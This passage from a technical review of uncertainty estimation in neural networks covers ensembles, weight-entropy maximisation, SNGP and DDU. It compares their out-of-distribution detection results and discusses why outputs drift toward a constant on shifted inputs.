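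Pearce and colleagues prove that this agreement with the posterior is exact for weights that do not affect the fit but may affect new predictions. Their proof assumes that the prior and the likelihood are both normal distributions over the weights, which is only approximately true for neural networks. For weights that the data constrain, the ensemble generally varies too little. In the example with a prior variance of 1, w₁ has a standard deviation of 0.032 under the true posterior but only 0.001 across anchored members. Drawing the anchors for w₁ with a variance of 1,001 would correct this, but the user would need to know how tightly the data constrain each weight, which is impractical in a large network.

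Randomised prior functions, the method of Osband and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the random part outside the trained weights. Each member computes

f(x) = g(x) + β·p(x),

where g is a trainable network, p is a random network that never changes, and the user sets the scale β by hand. On the training data, g learns to compensate for β·p. In the linear model, weight decay can shrink g's weight on x₂ to zero, and the members still disagree at (0, 3) because each outputs 3β times its own random weight. A small norm of the trained weights is therefore compatible with any amount of disagreement.

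β is also easier to control than the initialisation scale. Doubling β doubles the random network's contribution at every input, whereas the effect of doubling the starting weights depends on the number of layers. Pearce and colleagues note that the method carries over a noise distribution derived for linear regression, and that it has had some success in neural networks without reproducing their true posterior.

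Repulsive ensembles instead push the members apart during training. De Mathelin and colleagues group them with anchored ensembles as methods that assume distant weights produce different outputs. This assumption can fail, because compensated rescaling can move weights far apart without changing the function. Repulsion can also act on the functions themselves, as in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

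### Maximising the entropy of the weights

Anchors and prior functions need a scale from the user. De Mathelin and colleagues proposed learning the spread instead, in a method they first posted in September 2023 and published in 2025 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It looks for the widest distribution of weights that still fits the data acceptably. Entropy measures how wide a distribution is, and training minimises

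average training loss over sampled networks − λ × entropy of the weight distribution.

Each weight has the form w̄ + φz. The centre w̄ comes from an ordinary trained network and stays fixed, z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and φ is the spread that training adjusts. Up to constants, the entropy is the sum of log φ² over all weights. Unlike DARE's reward, the entropy doesn't depend on the centre, so the method changes the spread of the weights but not their average.

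For a linear model with squared error, the best spread follows in two steps. If feature k has a mean square of aₖ² in the training data, scattering its weight raises the average loss by aₖ²φₖ². Setting the derivative of aₖ²φₖ² − λ log φₖ² with respect to φₖ² to zero gives

φₖ² = λ/aₖ².

Every weight then adds the same amount, λ, to the training loss. In the two-feature example used for DARE, the same budget gives the weights variances of 0.025 and 2.5. DARE's formula gave 0 and 5, because its reward also depended on the size of the true weight.

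A normal prior with variance s² adds a term that limits the spread of the weights. The optimal variance becomes λ/(aₖ² + λ/s²), which equals s² for a feature that is always zero in training, as in the Bayesian output layer. Entropy maximisation is the limit as s² goes to infinity, where nothing limits the variance of a weight that has no effect on the training outputs. For example, the spread of c in the term c·ReLU(x − 10) grows for as long as training runs.

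De Mathelin and colleagues extend the argument to hidden layers, where a neuron's activation takes the place of the feature. Weights that take input from weakly active neurons get the most variance, so OOD inputs that activate these neurons cause disagreement, as in DARE. The result depends on an assumption about how activation functions preserve averages and squares, and they offer it as an explanation of the mechanism rather than an exact solution.

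When features are correlated, giving each weight an independent spread makes the outputs away from the training data vary less than they could at the same training loss. Suppose two features each have a mean square of 1, and the average of their product is 0.99. With λ = 0.01, independent spreads give both weights a variance of 0.01, and the outputs at (3, −3) have a standard deviation of 0.42. A second version of the method uses a singular value decomposition (SVD) to find combinations of features that barely vary. The difference between these two features is one such combination. Scaled to unit length, it has a mean square of 0.01. The SVD version gives the weights a variance of 1 in that direction, which raises the standard deviation at (3, −3) to 4.2 at the same training loss.

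De Mathelin and colleagues depart from the theory in one respect when implementing it. They replace the logarithm with the sum of the absolute values of φ, because they found that the logarithm made early training steps too large. This changes the best spread in the linear model from √λ/aₖ to λ/(2aₖ²), so a feature with a tenth of the typical size gets 100 times the usual spread instead of 10 times. The algorithm therefore favours quiet neurons more strongly than the theorem implies. The researchers save the learned spreads only while the validation loss is within two standard errors of the original network's loss.

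### Toy problems

The first tests used networks with three hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons. In the regression test, 100 training inputs formed two clusters, around −0.5 and 0.75, and the targets followed a wavy function. An ordinary ensemble, a standard Bayesian network and dropout (which samples networks by switching off random neurons) all became less certain outside the clusters, but much of the true function still lay outside their predicted intervals. Entropy maximisation with independent weights produced suitable intervals to the left and right of the data, but its intervals were too narrow in the gap between the clusters. The SVD version widened the intervals in the gap as well.

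The SVD version's intervals became very wide almost immediately outside the training data. De Mathelin and colleagues defend this, arguing that some networks fit the training points and take extreme values just outside them. A user who expects a smoother function can clip the random part of each weight after training, which narrows the intervals.

On the two-moons dataset, ordinary ensembles and dropout were again confident in empty regions behind the crescents. Entropy maximisation increased uncertainty there, though not everywhere, because the sigmoid output (the two-class form of softmax) can hide disagreement. The learned spreads of the weights were inversely related to neuron activity in all three hidden layers. In a standard Bayesian network, this relation was clear only in the first layer.

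### Detecting shifted data

For larger tests, de Mathelin and colleagues used eight regression datasets from the public UCI collection. They sorted the examples along the direction in which the inputs varied most. In the extrapolation test, they trained the networks on the middle half and tested whether they flagged the two outer quarters as unfamiliar. In the gap test, they trained on the outer quarters and tested on the middle half. They also reused the vehicle-counting images from the DARE experiments. The table gives the same detection score as for DARE, where 50 is chance. All the methods in the table used five trained networks, and the Bayesian and entropy methods drew 50 samples around each.

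| Method | UCI, extrapolation | UCI, gap | New cameras | Large buses | Changed weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 75.9 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| Anchored ensemble | 75.8 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Repulsive ensemble | 77.6 | 69.3 | 54.6 | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| Bayesian networks | 81.4 | 59.2 | 53.5 | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| Entropy, independent weights | 85.9 | 71.4 | 58.5 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
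| Entropy, SVD version | 92.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 | 88.6 | 86.7 |

The SVD version was well ahead in every column. With new cameras, it scored 96.9, compared with 58.5 for independent weights, so the directions in which the weights varied mattered far more there than random variation itself. A single network with the SVD version still scored 92.3 on new cameras. The researchers ran each UCI experiment once and each camera experiment three times.

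Anchoring and repulsion hardly improved on an ordinary ensemble, except that anchoring did better under changed weather. The comparison puts anchoring at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose its prior variance and penalty strength by the score on familiar validation data, a practice they themselves argue favours narrow distributions. Their own method was allowed a slightly worse validation loss. As in the DARE tests on these images, the uncertainty in the table combines predicted noise with variability across networks.

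The wide distribution makes poor predictions on familiar data. In the UCI extrapolation set-up, the average NLL on familiar test data was −0.69 for the ordinary ensemble and −0.04 for the SVD version (lower is better), and the average width of the prediction intervals rose from 1.00 to more than 50. Clipping the weights lowered these to −0.71 and 1.12. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore recommend using the full distribution to detect unfamiliar inputs and the clipped one to make predictions.

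The advantage was much smaller in image classification. OpenOOD, a public benchmark, compares more than 30 detection methods on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. A single network with entropy maximisation roughly matched an ordinary ensemble of five on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. An ensemble of five networks with entropy maximisation scored about 2 points higher, ranking first in two of the three categories and third in the other. The SVD version exists only for fully connected layers, which may explain part of why the advantage was smaller than in vehicle counting.

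Another group's work gives limited support. In *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Uncertainty Quantification (Student Abstract)*, Bala, Chauhan and Sethi (2026) combined entropy maximisation with a small additional model that estimates a classifier's uncertainty. They report better detection than earlier add-on methods on medical and natural images. This improvement comes from the whole combination, so it does not show how much weight entropy contributed.

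### Changing the spread alone

Two further experiments by de Mathelin and colleagues more cleanly separate the spread of the weights from their average size. They trained Bayesian networks on the UCI tasks with a prior variance of either 0.1 or 10¹⁰. Training could change the average weights in some networks, but in the others the averages stayed fixed at the values of a trained network, so the prior affected only the spread.

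| Distribution | Extrapolation, narrow prior | Extrapolation, wide prior | Gap, narrow prior | Gap, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages trained, independent weights | 65.9 | 69.2 | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| Averages fixed, independent weights | 76.1 | 77.5 | 52.4 | 55.9 |
| Averages fixed, SVD version | 79.5 | 84.3 | 65.6 | 78.3 |

The wide prior improved detection in every comparison. With fixed averages and independent weights, it added 1.4 and 3.5 points, and with the SVD version it added 4.8 and 12.7. This is good evidence that more spread helps even when the average weights do not change, and that it helps most along directions in which the training data barely vary. The wide prior also worsened the validation score in every case.

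The second experiment varied λ, the strength of the entropy reward, on the vehicle-counting images. With new cameras, raising λ from 0.1 to 100 increased the detection score from 53 to 97, while the validation loss hardly changed (1.11 and 1.12). At λ = 1,000, training became unstable and the score fell to 61. Entropy alone is an unreliable way to rank trained distributions. The best setting had the highest entropy in all three shifts, which fits De Mathelin and colleagues' conclusion that higher entropy goes with better detection, but λ = 1,000 always had the second-highest entropy and always detected worse than λ = 10.

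### Does disagreement reflect distance from the data?

D'Angelo and Henning dispute the common assumption that a Bayesian network should be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. If only two functions are possible and they differ everywhere, then once the data identify the right one, no uncertainty remains at any input, however far from the data. Uncertainty away from the data depends on which functions the prior allows and how probable it makes each one.

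For very wide networks, whose outputs follow a normal distribution under the prior, the posterior variance at an input x is

k(x, x) − the reduction due to the training points.

The kernel k(x, x′) is the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. If it depends only on the distance between the inputs and falls as they move apart, k(x, x) is constant and the reduction is large only near the data, so uncertainty reflects distance from the data. In ReLU networks, k(x, x) varies with x, and D'Angelo and Henning found no relation between these networks' kernel and a measure of distance. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters, a wide ReLU network's uncertainty followed the data visibly less well than a distance-based kernel's. Networks with a cosine activation function behaved much like the distance-based kernel. Networks of ordinary width showed similar patterns when sampled with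 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

The model f(x) = wx is the simplest example. After it is trained at x = 10, its variance at any input x is x² times the posterior variance of w. This variance is zero at x = 0, where there are no data, and just as small at −10 as at 10. Increasing the prior variance of w doesn't change the variance at 0. More generally, multiplying the prior variance of a linear output layer multiplies k by a constant, so if the targets have no noise, the ranking of inputs by uncertainty stays the same.

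D'Angelo and Henning also trained a very wide ReLU network to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, using 1,000 images per pair. They compared the test digit with the highest uncertainty to the picture of clothing with the lowest, and the digit's uncertainty was much higher. This shows that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap, but not that they overlap often.

De Mathelin and colleagues cite an earlier version of the argument, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), as evidence that standard methods produce too little diversity. They blame narrow priors and incomplete sampling of the weights that fit the data. Incomplete sampling cannot explain the results for very wide networks, because D'Angelo and Henning computed those posteriors exactly. De Mathelin and colleagues could best respond with their definition of uncertainty as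 the disagreement among all networks that fit the data. A flexible enough family of networks includes some that fit the data but disagree almost anywhere outside it. Their disagreement has to grow gradually with distance from the data only if the user assumes a limit on the slope of the functions the networks compute.

However, their learned distribution covers only part of that family. In a linear model without a bias, the SVD version's variance at x is λxᵀM⁻¹x, where M = XᵀX/n and n is the number of training examples. This measures how far x is from zero relative to the training inputs, so, like DARE's formula, it misses inputs that are unusual only because a usually active feature is off. Treating the bias as the weight of a constant feature makes the formula measure distance from the average training input instead. But if the data form two clusters, that average can lie in the empty gap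 between them, and the formula gives its lowest uncertainty there. Detecting the gap requires hidden neurons that respond differently there, which the toy regression network evidently had.

High uncertainty away from the data can also conflict with accurate extrapolation. D'Angelo and Henning compared two priors on periodic data. A distance-based prior became uncertain outside the training range, while a prior restricted to periodic functions stayed confident there and had about half the squared error on held-out test data (0.014 against 0.029). The vehicle-counting test involves a similar choice, as De Mathelin and colleagues acknowledge that a user might expect accurate counts from new cameras because mainly the background changes. The score of 96.9 means the SVD version was almost always more uncertain about images from new cameras than about familiar ones, whether or not its counts were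 wrong.

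## Networks with bounded weight matrices that keep inputs apart

Ensembles need several networks to measure uncertainty, and learned weight distributions need many draws. A single network can also flag an unfamiliar input if its internal features for that input lie far from its features for the training data. This works only if the layers keep different inputs apart. The approach keeps them apart by limiting the size of the weight matrices, whereas DARE makes weights as large as the fit allows.

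### Feature collapse

The features of an input are the outputs of the last hidden layer, which are all the output layer receives. In feature collapse, a network maps an OOD input to the same features as a familiar input, so later layers cannot distinguish the two. In the linear model with the unused input x₂, weight decay shrank w₂ almost to zero. If a hidden layer similarly dropped x₂ and passed on only 2x₁, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 300) would have identical features. Even an ensemble of very different output layers would then disagree by the same amount at both inputs.

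Training a classifier can cause this, because it rewards only features that help predict the training labels. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a classifier can discard much of its input if a shortcut fits the training data better.

A network that avoids collapse still needs an output that reflects distance from the data. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out that an ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on distance from its decision boundary. They argue that if the true labels of OOD inputs could be anything, the safest prediction in the worst case gives every class the same probability, so a network needs to detect when an input is far from the training data. This argument is weaker when the user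 has good reason to trust the extrapolation, as with the periodic data in D'Angelo and Henning's experiment.

### How residual blocks preserve distances

A residual block outputs x + g(x), where g is one or more ordinary layers and the skip connection adds the block's input unchanged. Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor c, with c below 1. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the skip connection carries their difference through intact, and g can change it by at most cd. Their new distance therefore lies between (1 − c)d and (1 + c)d. For a stack h of L such blocks,

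(1 − c)ᴸ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖h(u) − h(v)‖ ≤ (1 + c)ᴸ‖u − v‖.

The table gives the two factors for 10 blocks, and the last column gives the ratio of the upper factor to the lower one. An OOD input is certain to look less familiar than an ordinary test input only if its distance from the nearest training input is more than that ratio times the test input's distance from its own nearest training input.

| c | Lower factor | Upper factor | Upper divided by lower |
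|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

Setting c = 0.1 gives a useful guarantee, but each block can then change its input only slightly. Raising c to 0.9 makes the guarantee almost useless, although a trained network may preserve distances much better than the lower bound implies.

The lower factor comes from the skip connection. Without it, ten layers with spectral norm 0.9 shrink every distance to at most 0.35 of its original size, and may shrink it to zero. As the weights approach zero, a plain layer approaches a constant function, which erases the differences between inputs, while a residual block approaches a copy of its input, which preserves them.

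*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes that limiting spectral norms bounds the distance between features both above and below, relative to the distance between inputs. It also offers an alternative that appends the raw input to the learned features. This guarantees a lower bound whatever the weights, because the distance between the combined features can never be smaller than the distance between the inputs. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) limits spectral norms only in a classifier's final layers, and acknowledges that this enforces only the upper bound.

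The one-neuron block x + ReLU(−cx) gives some different inputs the same feature once c reaches 1. It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns a negative input x into (1 − c)x. At c = 0.9, distances between negative inputs shrink to a tenth. At c = 1, all negative inputs become 0. At c = 2, the block computes |x|, so −3 and 3 both become 3. A large c allows this but doesn't force it, since x + ReLU(6x) moves positive inputs further apart and leaves negative ones unchanged.

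### SNGP

Spectral normalisation caps the spectral norm of each weight matrix at a chosen value c. After each training step, the algorithm estimates each matrix's spectral norm λ. If λ exceeds c, it multiplies the matrix by c/λ.

The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues combines this cap with a Gaussian process output layer. The layer's kernel, exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), depends on the distance between the features h and h′ of two inputs. For regression with a single noise-free training point, the output variance at feature distance d from that point is 1 − exp(−d²), which is 0.22 at d = 0.5 and 0.98 at d = 2. If the hidden layers shrank an input distance of 5 to a feature distance of 0.5, the variance would be 0.22, but it would be almost 1 if they preserved the distance.

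An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so Liu and colleagues approximate it. They pass the features through 1,024 or more cosine functions with frozen random weights and train a linear layer on the results. Training uses the ordinary classification loss. They then calculate a distribution over the linear layer's weights, in a step similar to the exact formula for a Bayesian output layer in the previous section. Averaging over a few draws from this distribution gives the predicted probabilities.

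Far from all the training features, the average output of an exact Gaussian process with this kernel returns to zero. Average predictions there hardly vary across inputs, but different draws of the output layer still give different predictions. These draws show a narrower kind of variability than the networks in an ensemble, because they all share the same features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but notes this limitation.

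SNGP also treats output magnitude in the opposite way to DARE. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Liu and colleagues compute

K / (K + Σ exp(logit)),

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the score is 0.5 if all logits are zero and 0.0005 if one of them is 10. Small outputs therefore count as uncertain, whereas DARE relies on unusually large ones.

Liu and colleagues first tried the method on two moons and a similar problem with two inputs, using a network with 12 residual layers. With the Gaussian process layer alone, uncertainty still depended strongly on the decision boundary. Adding spectral normalisation made uncertainty follow distance from the data, much as in a Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs.

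For images, they trained Wide ResNet 28-10, a residual convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For text, they used the language model BERT to recognise requests to a chatbot with 150 services, and tested whether it flagged requests that belonged to none of them. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over ten runs. A perfect detector scores 1. The chance level depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs, so these scores cannot be compared with the detection scores in earlier tables.

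| Method | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 | 0.757 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 | 0.733 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 | 0.831 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 | 0.880 |
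| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 | 0.862 |

SNGP came first in all five tests and took 6 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 38 for the ensemble. Adding spectral normalisation to a network with a Gaussian process layer raised the score in every test, by 0.014 to 0.055. Without that layer, spectral normalisation raised the score on CIFAR-10 but left it unchanged or slightly lower elsewhere. This fits the idea that preserving distances is useful only if the output layer responds to them. The scores don't establish that spectral normalisation preserved distances in these networks.

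### The caps used in practice

The theorem does not cover the main experiments, because its lower bound needs c below 1 and Liu and colleagues set the cap at c = 6 for the image networks. With c = 6, the formula gives a negative lower factor for each block, which does not guarantee that inputs stay apart, and an upper factor of about 280 million for ten blocks.

The paper explains that a tighter cap on convolutional layers hurt accuracy. The algorithm doesn't precisely control the true spectral norm of a convolution, and other operations, such as batch normalisation, rescale the result, so the actual stretch of a block may be more or less than 6. The paper recommends trying several caps and keeping the smallest one that preserves accuracy, but it acknowledges that the two-sided bound may not hold with a large cap.

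With BERT, Liu and colleagues applied a cap of 0.95 to only one dense layer after the transformer layers. They did not cap the transformer layers because they thought BERT's pretrained features already preserved distances well enough. The dense layer has no skip connection, so the cap limits how much it can stretch distances but not how much it can shrink them. The theorem about residual blocks therefore cannot explain the improvement from 0.831 to 0.880 on chatbot requests.

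*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) also caps the batch normalisation layers, which puts an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch distances. A lower bound still requires each block's g to stretch distances by a factor below 1. Large caps remain in use. For example, the software library *probly* (2026) runs SNGP with a cap of 6. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025), by contrast, keeps the cap below 1, as the theorem requires.

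### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether a network whose features keep inputs apart needs a Gaussian process. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. It treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have low density under these distributions. DDU doesn't use the classifier's output to compute this density, so it can flag an input even if the classifier is confident about it.

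Mukhoti and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a cap of 3, again outside the theorem's range, for their experiments on handwritten digits. They also changed the blocks that reduce an image's resolution. In a standard residual network, the shortcut around such a block keeps one pixel position from each 2 × 2 patch, so it is no longer an exact copy. DDU instead averages all four positions, but different patches with the same mean still give the same value.

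With Wide ResNet 28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, DDU scored 97.9 for detecting images of house numbers, on the scale used for DARE, where 50 is chance. An ensemble of five networks scored 97.7, an ordinary network with softmax 94.4 and SNGP 94.0. However, SNGP beat the ordinary network at detecting CIFAR-100 images, by 91.1 to 89.4. SNGP's advantage was therefore less consistent than in the original experiments, though the two groups used different uncertainty scores and measures of success.

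The next table shows the effect of spectral normalisation alone. All rows use feature density as the uncertainty score, and the results are averages over 25 runs. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network without skip connections, and Tiny ImageNet is another collection of small photographs.

| Network | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
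|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, no cap | 96.1 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 78.1 |
| Wide ResNet, cap | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 83.1 |
| VGG-16, no cap | 89.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| VGG-16, cap | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 76.0 | 74.1 |

In Wide ResNet, which has skip connections, the cap added 5.0 points in one comparison, 1.8 in another and less than half a point in the other three. In VGG-16, which has none, it changed no score by more than 0.4 points, as expected if small weights cannot prevent collapse without a skip connection. The gap between the two architectures was larger than the cap's effect in most comparisons, and Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that skip connections probably matter more than the cap. But the two networks differ in other ways too, and Wide ResNet was the more accurate classifier (96.0% against 93.6% on CIFAR-10), so the table does not show that skip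 connections alone caused the gap.

The cap also improved detection by a method that does not use feature distance. This method uses softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the cap raised its score for detecting house numbers from 77.4 to 85.4. Spectral normalisation may therefore improve detection by regularising the classifier in some other way.

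Two later comparisons suggest that the cap plays a small role. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* found little difference with and without a cap of 3 in a smaller residual network trained on CIFAR-10. For the ordinary classifier, the score for detecting house numbers went from 94.5 to 94.1. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against feature collapse to residual connections. Combining them with a limit on stretching improved detection on simple tasks but not significantly on more complex ones.

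### Detection, errors and the choice of distance

A network can be right about an unfamiliar input, so Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises as predictions get worse. They applied three methods to increasingly corrupted images: SNGP, DDU and an earlier method that limits the network's slopes. They also extended such methods to labelling every pixel of real and simulated street scenes. The methods detected unfamiliar datasets well, but their uncertainty predicted performance poorly under gradual shifts. The strength of some constraints on the features was only weakly related to either result.

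This seems to conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SNGP had a calibration error of 0.090, compared with 0.153 for an ordinary network and 0.087 for the ensemble. Postels and colleagues overlook this test when they write that Liu and colleagues checked calibration only on in-distribution data. The two groups also measured different things. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which predictions are wrong.

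A suitable distance is also hard to choose for data such as images, as Postels and colleagues caution. Spectral normalisation relates feature distances to Euclidean distances between raw inputs, but brightening a photograph moves it far in pixel space without changing what it shows. Preserving such differences can also harm predictions. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* reports that the two-sided constraint lowered accuracy on shifted data. Networks trained on plain digits did worse on coloured digits when the constraint made them encode colour. They would have extrapolated better by discarding colour, even though that is feature collapse.

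Researchers have since tried to enforce the lower bound more directly. In *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025), a model trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images better with a penalty on both stretching and shrinking than with a penalty on spectral norms alone. Both penalties substantially reduced calibration error. SNGP is also still used in its original form. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) found that it made less confident predictions on unfamiliar medical images than an ordinary network did.

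Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial targets from known families of functions. This let them calculate how uncertain a method should be at each input, instead of judging it by whether it flags unfamiliar data. Of the 17 methods they compared, SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct uncertainty. The tasks were regression on tabular data, where Euclidean distance may be more meaningful than it is between images. The ranking is evidence for SNGP as a whole and does not separate the effect of its weight cap from that of its output layer.

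## Image and text models whose outputs drift to a constant

SNGP's output layer makes the average prediction return to zero far from the training features. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary networks often behave similarly without being designed to. As images or texts became less like the training data, the networks' predictions became more alike and moved towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best single output for a network that ignores its input. Kang and colleagues' explanation is the main theoretical argument that a small norm makes outputs vary less across inputs.

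### The constant for each loss

Kang and colleagues used three losses, each with its own OCS.

- Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Its OCS gives each class its share of the training labels. If 70 of 100 training images show cats and 30 show dogs, the OCS is 70% cat and 30% dog for every image.
- For squared error, the OCS is the average target. With targets of 0, 0 and 6, it is 2.
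- With a Gaussian likelihood, the network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each input, and the loss is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². The OCS is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels. For three people aged 20, 40 and 60, it is a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 16.3.

With cross-entropy or a Gaussian likelihood, the OCS is usually a very uncertain prediction, so a network's predictions become less confident as they drift towards it. A network trained with squared error has no output for uncertainty, and its predictions approach the average label.

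### Drift across eight datasets

The experiments used seven image datasets and one text dataset. The table lists the shift between training and test inputs, along with the training settings, which are relevant to weight norm. Two of the datasets come from BREEDS. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Dataset | Shifted inputs | Network | Optimiser | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificially corrupted images | ResNet20 | SGD | 0.0001 |
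| ImageNet | Sketches and artistic renditions | ResNet50 | SGD | 0.0001 |
| BREEDS (two) | New subtypes of the same classes | ResNet18 | SGD | 0.00005 |
| OfficeHome | Other picture styles | ResNet50 | Adam | 0 |
| SkinLesionPixels | Patients from other countries | ResNet34 | Adam | 0 |
| UTKFace | Blurred faces | VGG-style | Adam | 0 |
| Amazon reviews | Other reviewers | DistilBERT | AdamW | 0.01 |

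Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability that the classifier assigned to the test inputs being test inputs. It is 0.5 if the classifier can't distinguish the two sets and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the OCS. They used mean squared error for the squared-error models and, for the others, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They trained every model five times.

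Test sets with higher OOD scores had predictions closer to the OCS. The trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and kinds of shift. It also implies a loss of variability across inputs, because for squared error

average squared distance to the OCS = variance across inputs + (average output − OCS)².

On ordinary test data, a well-fitted network's average output is close to the average label, so nearly all of the distance is variance. On OOD data, the variance cannot exceed the distance, so if the distance falls, the variance must fall too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence splits in the same way. The experiments did not measure variability across networks, which is separate from this variance.

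Shrinking outputs can't fully explain the drift toward the OCS, because the Gaussian models' predicted variance grew as the inputs became less familiar. Shrinkage could explain the drift in a classifier with equally common classes, where logits of zero give every class the same probability, which is also the OCS.

The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To strengthen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the OOD reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the average prediction closer to the OCS. They also acknowledge that the OOD score measures how easy it is to tell two datasets apart, which doesn't always match how hard the new one is for the model. For example, a subset of the training images that all share one feature would score high even though the network handles them well.

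### How the features fade

In a layer with incoming features φ and weight matrix W, only the product Wφ depends on the input. Kang and colleagues compared the average squared norm of Wφ on shifted and ordinary inputs, using rotated digits for a four-layer MNIST network and noisy photographs for a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. In the later layers, Wφ shrank as the rotation or noise increased, and the shrinkage grew from layer to layer.

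The researchers attribute the loss to poor alignment between features and weights. A trained weight matrix stretches a few directions strongly and most others weakly. Features of training inputs lay mostly along the strong directions, while features of shifted inputs had a smaller share of their length along them. For example, suppose W doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by 10. The features (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 3) are equally long, but W turns them into (6, 0.05) and (1, 0.3). The squared length of the second result is about 3% of that of the first.

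As Wφ shrinks, the biases, which are the same for every input, make up more of the layer's output. Kang and colleagues set the input-dependent part to zero at a late layer and let the remaining layers compute the output from the biases alone. The result closely matched the OCS for both cross-entropy and squared error.

A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed the same patterns, as did smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. These measurements show that shrinking features and drifting outputs occur together. A stronger test would restore the features of out-of-distribution inputs to their usual size and check whether the drift disappears.

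### From small norm to a few strong directions

To explain why trained matrices have so few strong directions, Kang and colleagues turned to a simplified setting. The network is a bias-free ReLU classifier for two classes, labelled −1 and +1. Training uses gradient flow on the exponential loss exp(−y·f(x)). Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, restate the known result for this setting. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, the proportions between its weights converge to a stationary point of the problem

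minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, a two-layer ReLU network that starts from random weights has a nonzero chance of ending at a point that is not even a local minimum of the norm. Fully connected linear networks always reach the global minimum.

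The norm grows without limit. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the result to networks with skip connections and many smooth activation functions, provided that training first reaches a sufficiently low loss. They also showed that after training time t, the norm is roughly proportional to (log t)^(1/M), where M is the number of weight layers in a plain ReLU network. With three layers, going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 increases the norm by only about 26%.

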